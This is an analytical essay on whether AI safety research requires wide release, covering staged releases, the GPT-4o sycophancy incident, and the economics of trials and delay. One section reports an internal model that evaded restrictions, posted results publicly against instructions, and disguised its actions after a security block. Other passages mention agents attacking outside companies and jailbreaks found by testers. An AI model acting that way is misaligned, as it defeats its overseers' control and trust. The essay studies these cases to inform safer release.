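A developer that accepts only that the research requires building the system can build it and use it only for tests. Use by staff already counts as deployment and brings the risks of theft and runaway agents, but it doesn't expose millions of people to the model. Only a need for wide release is a reason to release a finished model to the public, and much of the evidence people offer for that need instead supports a weaker claim, that the research requires building the system or letting staff use it.

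### Evidence for building, using and releasing

According to TechSpot, in 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared worrying about human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets had been invented. This is a fair point about designing safeguards for a machine that nobody knows how to build, but it doesn't address when to deploy the machine once it exists. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said it would be "stupid" to build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand people without testing it. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers, so some of the lessons did come from wide use.

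Amodei's remark that safety researchers could learn little from the weak models of 2023 is also about which systems exist, not who should be able to use them.

OpenAI makes the fullest case for learning from release. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. If that were true, developers would have to practice for the jump by treating weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its early model GPT-2. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". Altman (2026) adds in *Our principles* that society has to adapt to each new level of capability, which "cannot be done in a vacuum". He now thinks the worry about GPT-2 was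 misplaced.

GPT-2 is a reasonable example of how badly developers can predict the effects of a release, although the harmlessness of a very weak model is little evidence that strong ones are safe. The argument about steady progress depends on how much each system resembles the next and how quickly people learn from each release. If a harm takes a year to show up and a company releases a new model every two months, the company will have released about six more by the time anyone notices the harm.

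The argument also doesn't establish how many people have to use each system. OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to its models through an API in June 2020, and two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. This is good evidence that use reveals things research alone would miss. But the evidence came from people building on a service that OpenAI controlled, so it mainly supports the claim that some people have to use the system.

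OpenAI seems to accept this, at least for dangerous models. It says it may restrict them to trusted users or controlled settings, or release what an AI has made instead of the AI itself. Altman expects periods when developers will have to solve serious safety problems before going further. *When progress requires pacing* describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it worked on safeguards.

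A company could give independent researchers access to a frontier model without releasing it to everyone. This weakens one of the better arguments for wide release, which is that a university group without special approval can't study a model until the company releases it, so a long delay holds up public research too.

### Collingridge and Wildavsky

The dispute is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control "has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have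 foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now the harms are well known, but cars are hard to change because too many other things depend on them.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build their social and economic lives around it. Collingridge wanted people to respond to this problem by favouring decisions that are easy to correct, rather than by releasing a technology such as AI and seeing what happens. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he thought society should avoid any decision that it can't take in small steps.

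A model with downloadable weights does badly by this standard. So does one that thousands of companies have reorganised their work around, even if the developer could switch it off in a minute.

Croy found a weakness in this remedy. Keeping the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some idea of what might go wrong. Collingridge had said that nobody could know this early on, but Croy replied that ignorance comes in degrees. In 1990, people could predict the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have predicted those of petrol cars. The effects of a new version of a popular chatbot are also relatively predictable, since hundreds of millions of people have used its predecessors, while those of agents that work unattended for days are harder to predict.

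After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky rejected the idea that nobody should try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argued that people learn from errors, and that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Proving that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. Doing nothing is also risky, because it leaves existing dangers in place.

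In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, Aaron Wildavsky contrasts anticipation, or preventing harm in advance, with resilience, or recovering from harm and learning from it. He thought resilience was usually better. Martin Katzman's review of the book suggests that anticipation works well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic. With an unfamiliar technology, it may be more cost-effective to build up a general ability to respond to emergencies. AI developers can do a lot of this before a release, for example by rehearsing how they would withdraw the model.

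Wildavsky's criticism is strong against people who want proof of safety before deployment, but much weaker against those who want a particular set of tests finished first. It also doesn't apply easily to the way companies now release AI. He wanted many varied trials, and wrote that he would "prefer to diversify rather than unify risks". A company that gives the same model to hundreds of millions of people in the same week is running a single trial, and any mistake reaches all of them at once.

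### Harms that depend on users and institutions

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) give another reason to doubt that laboratory research could ever be complete. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that most questions about safety make sense only once someone has specified where and how people will use a model. In phishing, for example, a criminal tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email might only mention an urgent deadline, and the harmful part is on the linked page, which the model never sees. The model therefore couldn't reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing all requests for emails.

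Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in email scanners. This undermines the idea that a company can certify a model as safe by testing it in isolation, but it doesn't mean researchers need the model to be released. They can study how well email scanners catch AI-written messages without giving criminals access to the AI. If the most important defences are outside the model, the people who run them need time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want red-teaming to provide early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

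They were writing mainly about misuse, and acknowledged that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, says that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. That seems right, and agents have made measures in the model more important. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no malicious user, so how OpenAI trained them must be part of the explanation.

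Still, some harms do depend heavily on people and institutions.

| Harm | What researchers can study before release | What they will probably miss | How easily the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | Whether the model flatters users or encourages them to withdraw from friends | What a year of nightly conversations does to a lonely person | It can change the model in days, but the person may take much longer to recover |
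| Effects on work | Which tasks the model can do, and how much time it saves | Whether employers retrain staff, stop hiring or demand more output | Hardly at all once companies have reorganised |
| New forms of misuse | Whether the model helps with crimes that testers know about | Schemes that criminals have yet to invent | It can close accounts, unless the weights are public |
| Agents exceeding their permissions | Long tasks in a sealed environment | Unusual mixtures of tools and instructions in real workplaces | It can stop the agent, but not always reverse what the agent did |

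One reason laboratory tests miss these harms is that they are short. A tester might spend an afternoon looking for faults in a chatbot that a user may confide in for a year. Another is that people respond to what other people do. If a few job applicants use AI to write better cover letters, they may get more interviews. If every applicant does, employers may stop reading cover letters. A study of a hundred applicants would not show this, however carefully researchers ran it.

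Harms of this last kind are the strongest reason to think the research needs wide use. But many of them develop over years and depend on AI models in general more than on any single model. Researchers can learn a good deal about them from models already on sale, so delaying the next model's release by two months would hardly interrupt the work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented example of a harm that tests missed and that became apparent after release. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the incident.

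The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

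Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on the model, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was researching emotional reliance. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it.

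Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, were concerned about the change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Users were publishing alarming examples. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for encouragement, which it provided, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

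Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

People who think research requires wide release can fairly point out that OpenAI had run automated tests, expert reviews and a user trial, and still missed a problem that the public exposed within days. The company concluded that its tests "won't catch everything". It also learned how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

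On balance, though, the case weakens the objection more than it supports it. OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, its written rules discouraged it, and its testers had noticed something odd. It could have built the missing test beforehand, since it built one soon afterwards. The user trial failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Collecting the same ratings from a thousand times as many users would have made the result more precise without correcting this error. OpenAI could also have learned that people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice by studying how they used the previous version.

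The release also revealed little about lasting effects. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but the update was fully available for only about three days. Users had time to notice an irritating tone, but three days was far too short to find out whether a sycophantic chatbot makes people more isolated over a year. OpenAI was right to withdraw the update, though doing so ended the only large trial of that question.

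### A failure found before release

In 2026 OpenAI found a more serious set of problems in a model before the public could use it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Around May, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff then used it in a limited and monitored way, and saw it do things that the existing tests had not revealed.

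Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way around it. In one case, it was told to report its results only on an internal channel, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and disguised its actions after a security check blocked its first attempt. Many of its individual steps looked acceptable, so controls that checked one action at a time could miss their combined effect.

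OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop the sequence. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited internal access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

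OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and it was one in the sense that staff were using the model, but the company didn't need customers to use it to find the problems. It is also less clear than OpenAI suggests that the model had to be doing real work for the problems to appear. The unauthorised post happened during what the company calls an internal evaluation, in which the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Longer and more realistic tests might therefore have found at least some of these failures before staff began relying on the model.

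The case also shows that limited use can have effects outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen the model's idea, and six later record-breaking entries in the same competition cited it. The idea was harmless, even helpful, but OpenAI could not have taken back a dangerous one either. What the company learned from this internal use also did not protect outsiders from another kind. Within days of publishing its account, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked outside companies during a hacking test.

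This is OpenAI's account of its own model, and the staff who used it were experts who knew to watch for trouble. Their experience is little evidence of how teenagers or small businesses would fare with the same model. But problems found inside a company can be enough to stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of another model over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*, identifies it as GPT-6.1 Astra.

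### What could replace evidence from wide release?

Simulation is the cheapest substitute for deployment. Researchers can rebuild a workplace in software, or have one model play a user while another answers. OpenAI's replays show how useful this can be when the simulation starts from real events. Such tests are best at catching failures like those already seen, and even then, OpenAI notes that the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour in the replays. Simulated users are a bigger problem, because a model playing a lonely teenager can help show whether a chatbot flatters but can't become dependent on the chatbot. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a simulation.

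Another approach is to build deliberately flawed models and see whether the tests catch them. Before April 2025, for example, OpenAI could have trained a version of GPT-4o to flatter people and put it through the normal pre-launch review. If the model had passed, the company would have learned that its review could miss flattery, without exposing any customers to it. This is valuable because a clean result means little if the tests would have missed the problem anyway. But researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The method also can't show how a flaw would affect people.

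Trials with volunteers can be finished without deploying the system. Researchers could randomly give some people the new model and others the old one, and follow both groups for months. They would have to measure not only satisfaction but also sleep, friendships or debts, which OpenAI's A/B test did not measure.

Such trials can be large and still involve far fewer people than a full release. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial of 10,000 people has about a 90% chance of harming nobody, so researchers would probably miss the danger. A trial of 300,000 has about a 95% chance of producing at least one case, and would harm three people on average. Releasing the update to 500 million people would harm about 5,000.

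Those three cases would be hard to recognise. If 30 of the 300,000 people would have had a similar crisis anyway, three more would not stand out, and researchers would need a much larger trial or a closer look at each case. Releasing the model to everyone at once would not help, because it would leave no comparable group of people without it. Trials also take time, and a developer that replaces its model every two months will have replaced the one being studied before a year-long trial ends. The results would still be useful if the new model resembled the old one, but researchers would have to show that it did. Even a very large trial would miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone has the technology, such as employers giving up on cover letters.

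### Errors that nobody could learn from

Bostrom's point that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe limits this objection too. Wildavsky disliked excessive caution, but he had accepted a similar point much earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that when the slightest error could cause a catastrophe throughout a system, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Ten years later, in *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

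An OpenAI safety employee who resigned in the autumn of 2026 believes the time for trial and error in AI is over. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) reports the former employee's criticism that the company's fast pace makes failures more likely. Whether trial and error is over surely depends on whether people could recover from the errors.

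The argument that researchers need wide release fails for permanent disasters, because if the evidence can come only from a disaster, getting it means letting the disaster happen. Developers then have to rely on whatever they can learn before release, however incomplete. For harms that people can recover from, some of the research can reasonably wait until after release, provided somebody is ready to notice the harm and the developer can act on it.

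This reply works less well for dangers that nobody can demonstrate. People can imagine a fatal outcome for almost any technology, and Wildavsky was right that having to rule out every such outcome would stop all new technology. Researchers therefore need some evidence that a particular model could cause the disaster, such as a controlled trial of how much it helps biologists. They usually can't get that evidence until the model has been built, and building it already creates some of the risk.

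The reply also works better for sudden disasters than for slow ones. A country could come to depend on AI for its hospitals, courts and power grid through hundreds of small decisions, each of which looked easy to reverse at the time. Reviewers might find nothing in each new model that society could not survive, and miss that society was losing the ability to function without AI.

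## Can gradual release supply the missing evidence?

Gradual release means opening a model to larger and larger groups, with checks between the steps. It is a middle position between finishing the research first and releasing the model to see what happens. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as a way to fix problems and gain confidence before a model reaches a wider audience.

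A developer planning a gradual release has to decide who gets access at each step, what to measure, what result would stop the next step, and how to take access back. Companies already do this for ordinary software updates with "canary releases", in which they give the new version to a small share of users and automatically restore the old one if certain warning signs appear. For AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests signs such as leaked data or an unusual pattern in the tools an agent uses. Choosing the signs beforehand helps, because a company that decides afterwards what counts as a bad result can usually find a reason to continue.

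A developer can withdraw access only if it keeps control of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises two influential ideas about model release. Solaiman describes release as a gradient from fully closed models, through staged release and API access, to weights that anyone can download. Shevlane's "structured access" means offering a model through an interface where the developer can enforce rules, watch for misuse and cut users off.

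Three releases show how differently the steps can work.

| Date | Model | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2, smallest version | Anyone |
| May 2019 | GPT-2, about a quarter of full size | Anyone |
| August 2019 | GPT-2, about half of full size | Anyone, while four research groups studied the full model |
| November 2019 | GPT-2, full size | Anyone |
| April 7, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
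| June 2, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| June 26, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A small group of organisations known to the US government |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | The public, with fewer restrictions for vetted users |

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce convincing false text. It released the model in four sizes, leaving time between releases to study the risks and benefits, as it explains in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Each release put weights on the internet, so OpenAI could withhold the next size but could not take back the weights it had already published.

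OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 did produce evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The quarter-size model scored 6.07, the half-size model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model because the last increase was so small. This is a sensible use of gradual release, since comparing two sizes gives some indication of what the next one will add.

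Other findings were less encouraging. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use.

In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the half-size model could change its plans, but it didn't specify what finding would be bad enough to do so. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and other organisations released larger models before November. OpenAI completed the gradual release partly to give other developers an example of one.

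It reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. It had no way to watch what people did with downloaded copies. Outside researchers could see almost everything because they had the model itself. MIT Technology Review reported that the research partners put numbers on threats that had previously been speculative.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Simon Willison supported the decision on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The first users were organisations that maintain important software, and they used the model to look for flaws in their own code.

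By May 22 they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and serious.

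The most useful discovery, which no test of the model alone would have shown, was that flaws had become easy to find but were still hard for people to fix. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 14%. Many reports were recent, so the share would have risen, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

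The release produced much less evidence about misuse, because the partners were defenders with little reason to misuse it. It served more to give them a head start than to test what attackers would do.

Outsiders could read a 244-page system card and results from testers such as AISI. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the card as Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling commercially. Outsiders could not see most of what the partners had found, because publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it meant that other researchers couldn't check the reported totals.

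Anthropic made general release conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, but gave no measure of "strong enough". On June 2, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop such safeguards. Seven days later, it released Fable 5, a newer model with new safeguards, to the public. Testers had been attacking those safeguards for weeks, so the safeguards were probably further along than the announcement implied. Still, outsiders could not have predicted the release date from the condition.

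### GPT-5.6

OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in ability and price. Separately, it limited initial access to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Techopedia reports that the government cleared the general release 12 days later.

OpenAI wanted to learn whether its safeguards prevented misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. Vetted organisations could help answer the second question but were not much help with the first. Most of the evidence on misuse came from people OpenAI had asked to attack the system.

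OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI released the models anyway, arguing that severe harm takes a long chain of actions and that its safeguards could interrupt the chain at several points. That argument may be right, but repeated failures of one safeguard were not enough to stop the next step in the release.

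OpenAI's arrangements for withdrawing access were better developed. The company can watch an account more closely, block more of its requests, remove its access to advanced biology and hacking abilities, or ban it. This lets OpenAI stop one dangerous user without taking the model away from everyone else. OpenAI also lets vetted security and biology researchers apply for looser restrictions, but still monitors those researchers.

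OpenAI also tried to predict how Sol would behave in a wider release. It took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had Sol write the final reply in each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. For example, it forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. When OpenAI tested the method on GPT-5.5, the results typically differed from that model's real record by a factor of 1.2. The simulation provides some of the evidence that the first step of a gradual release would, without exposing anyone to the new model. But it can't show how people would change their behaviour in response to Sol, and outsiders can't repeat it without access to users' private conversations.

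A gradual release to customers does little about dangers inside the company. None of these steps covered OpenAI's internal use, where copies of Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind most of that attack, according to a company statement quoted by Nolan.

### How much can each step detect?

The arithmetic of clean trials also applies to each step of a release. If a harm occurs on average once in r independent uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in N uses is

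1 − (1 − 1/r)^N

| How often the harm occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 uses | In 300,000 uses | In 30 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 100,000 uses | 10% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Once in 10 million uses | 0.1% | 3% | 95% |

These figures assume that people notice and report every case of harm. If they notice and report only one in ten, a step of 300,000 uses has a 26% chance of revealing a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses. The developer would then need 3 million uses for a 95% chance.

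A popular model that handles a billion queries a day reaches the 300,000 uses needed in about 26 seconds. Noticing a problem takes much longer. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem with its sycophantic GPT-4o update. If it had released the update to 1% of its 500 million weekly users for a week, and paid attention to complaints as well as ratings, it could probably have learned the same thing while exposing only 5 million people. The length of each release step should therefore depend mainly on how long a harm takes to become visible.

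Gradual release works well for harms that are fairly frequent, mild and quickly visible, such as an irritating tone or a filter that blocks harmless requests. It fails when even the first occurrence would be a disaster. If a model causes a catastrophe once in 10 million uses, the developer has a 97% chance of missing the danger during a release stage of 300,000 uses and a 3% chance of discovering it by causing the catastrophe.

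Blocked attempts can warn a developer before an attack succeeds. Suppose the safeguards block 1,000 attempts for every successful attack. Attempts would then occur once in 10,000 uses, so a release step of 300,000 uses would produce about 30 of them, and the developer could stop there. But this works only if monitors recognise the attempts, and attackers may not try until the model is easier to get.

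### Conditions for a responsible experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) argues that introducing any technology people have little experience operating is a social experiment. He compared three codes of ethics for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their rules into 16 conditions for running such an experiment responsibly.

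| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
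| Justice | Protect or exclude vulnerable people, or make sure they benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; make harm reversible, or compensate for it |

The framework supports gradual release, but only after researchers have tried every reasonable alternative. A developer could not skip a test for sycophancy on the grounds that users would soon report the problem.

Medical researchers normally ask each participant for consent. Van de Poel thinks this would not work for most technologies, because many of the risks are collective and any one person could veto something that benefits everyone else. He relies instead on approval by legitimate public bodies, together with protections for individuals. The government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview was a weak version of such approval, since the public could not see what standard officials applied.

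The right to withdraw is even harder to provide. A ChatGPT user can close an account, but someone whose hospital is hacked with an AI model's help may never have used one. The best substitute is probably for the developer to stop the experiment and compensate the victims, but the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 announcements included no promise of compensation.

The 16 conditions are more useful as a list of things to settle before the trial, because they don't specify how much monitoring is enough or which harm should end it. Other researchers have since applied them to AI in workplaces in *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*.

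### Should trial release be compulsory?

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes an economic case for compulsory trials. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone immediately, or release it to a limited group first and then decide whether to release it widely. Without regulation, the developer tends to expose too many people, because it bears only part of the harm it does to others and is more optimistic than the rest of society about how large that harm will be.

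If m people take part in a trial, the chance that it produces an answer is (m/k)^α, where k is the number of participants that guarantees an answer and α is less than 1. If k is a million and α is 0.5, a trial of 10,000 people has a 10% chance of producing an answer and one of 250,000 has a 50% chance. Each early participant therefore raises the chance of an answer by more than each later one, which favours starting small.

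An example with invented numbers shows why trials can be valuable. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of benefiting society by 100 units and a 40% chance of harming it by 300. Releasing it to everyone would lose 60 units on average, and never releasing it would gain nothing. Testing it on 1% of the population would lose about 0.6 on average. If the trial always revealed whether the system was beneficial or harmful, a regulator could then release it to everyone or withdraw it accordingly, for an average gain of about 59.

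In the economists' model, making developers pay for the harm they cause works if everyone agrees about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. A regulator that knew what the developer believed could correct for this optimism with a tax set in advance, but the developer would have a reason to feign pessimism to lower the tax. The economists therefore favour a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows release or requires a trial. After a trial, it either approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

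British financial regulators did something similar in 2015, when they began letting firms test products on limited numbers of customers. More than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. For AI, the second stage would need a legal power to withdraw a model, and Amodei has called for unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed".

The argument is persuasive for harms that appear quickly and would end if the system were withdrawn, but weaker for other harms. The economists treat an irreversible release as a special case in which later decisions don't matter. A trial then has no value, and the choice is to release the system to everyone or to nobody. They also assume that short-run harm equals long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero. But emotional dependence probably grows over time, so a short trial would tend to make a system look safer than it is.

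*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* has changed its conclusions since the 2023 version, which found that compulsory testing or regulatory approval would not be enough and favoured combining tests with liability. The general case for trials seems sound, but the best legal design depends on details that economists can reasonably model in different ways.

### What early users cannot show

The restricted phase of GPT-5.6 lasted about 12 days, which is too short to learn much about loneliness, employment or skills. Other technologies have the same problem on a larger scale. Van de Poel points out that people have used nuclear power for more than fifty years but have very little experience of storing its waste, which must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

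A year-long randomised trial would reveal more about slow harms, but companies rarely have a commercial reason to wait that long. The comparison would also become less reliable as people without the new model tried similar ones elsewhere.

Early access also tends to leave out the people whose use of a model raises the most concern. Individual consumers could not join or apply for the GPT-5.6 preview, and participants needed an OpenAI account representative, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. The preview could show how a software company would use the model, but not how a depressed teenager or a fraudster would. Excluding vulnerable people is often right, and van de Poel's conditions allow for it, but developers then first learn how a model affects them when they release it to everyone. Small, closely supervised trials with volunteers from vulnerable groups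 would be better than waiting for general release.

### Published weights and impatient rivals

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of the benefits of gradual release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that people can then copy the model, modify it and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* argues that a real experiment should be one that can, in principle, be stopped. By that standard, publishing weights is not an experiment, even if the developer times the release carefully.

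Safeguards don't solve this because, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people can undo them in any model with enough further training. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that some methods for making models resistant to such changes failed after training on fewer than 100 examples, but it found more promise in removing dangerous material from the training data. Most users lack the skill or desire to remove safeguards, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that highly motivated attackers may do so, and may also use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

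A developer can still proceed in steps, for example by offering the model through an API for several months and then publishing the weights if nothing serious happened. It would also have to test a version with the safeguards removed, because good behaviour behind an API is weak evidence of what people could do with their own copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a similar tiered approach, with no release at all for models that developers can't release safely. Waiting to publish the weights would delay some valuable work, since independent researchers can study an open model without anyone's permission.

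Rivals may not wait for a gradual release to finish. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI got close sooner. On June 26, 80 days after Mythos Preview's launch, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of turning software flaws into attacks.

Competitors do sometimes delay releases. In 2019, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also chose not to release their largest GPT-2-style models immediately. But a developer can't count on competitors to do this, and a compulsory trial in one country would not bind a company that publishes weights in another.

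How much a rival's release matters depends on the danger. If attackers can get the same hacking ability from a rival's model, each further month of restricted access protects people less. If the danger is a flaw in one company's model, such as a tendency to flatter users or delete their files, a rival's release doesn't reduce the value of finding that flaw before wide release.

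## How long should deployment wait, and what does waiting cost?

Delaying a useful system deprives people of its benefits every day, so a delay is worthwhile only if researchers have a high enough chance of learning something that would change the decision. A short calculation shows how high that chance must be.

### A rule for when waiting pays

Suppose a system has a probability p of being disastrous, in which case deploying it causes a loss of L. If it is safe, it brings a benefit of B each year. The developer can deploy it now or wait d years while researchers study it. If the system is disastrous, the researchers have a probability q of discovering this during the wait, and if they do, the developer does not deploy it.

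If the system is safe, which has probability 1 − p, waiting costs B × d. If it is disastrous, waiting avoids the loss only when the researchers find the danger. On average, waiting therefore pays if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × B × d

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster (p = 0.1), the disaster would do 500 units of harm (L = 500), and a safe system would provide 10 units of benefit a year (B = 10). These numbers are invented, and they make the disaster as bad as losing 50 years of benefits. Delaying deployment by a year (d = 1) loses 9 units of expected benefit, because there is a 90% chance that the system is safe. The expected gain is 50 × q, where q is the chance that research during the delay would prevent the disaster. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if q is above 0.18. If researchers can learn nothing without deployment, q is zero and waiting is never worthwhile, however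 terrible the disaster would be.

Shorter delays are much easier to justify. With the same numbers, a month's wait is worthwhile if the researchers have more than a 1.5% chance of finding the danger. But if the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000, a month's wait would do more harm than good, even with perfect research.

The rule can also show how long to wait, because q grows with the delay d. Suppose researchers find hidden dangers at a steady rate k, so that q = 1 − e^(−kd). The best delay is then ln(k × p × L / ((1 − p) × B)) / k, or zero if that is negative.

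| Research speed (k) | Chance of finding the danger within a year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | None |
| 0.2 | 18% | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 39% | 2 years |
| 1 | 63% | 21 months |
| 5 | 99% | 8 months |

The longest delays make sense when research moves at a moderate speed. If research is slow, waiting achieves little, so a short delay or none is better. A fairly short delay also makes sense when research is fast, because the work is soon done.

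### What the rule leaves out

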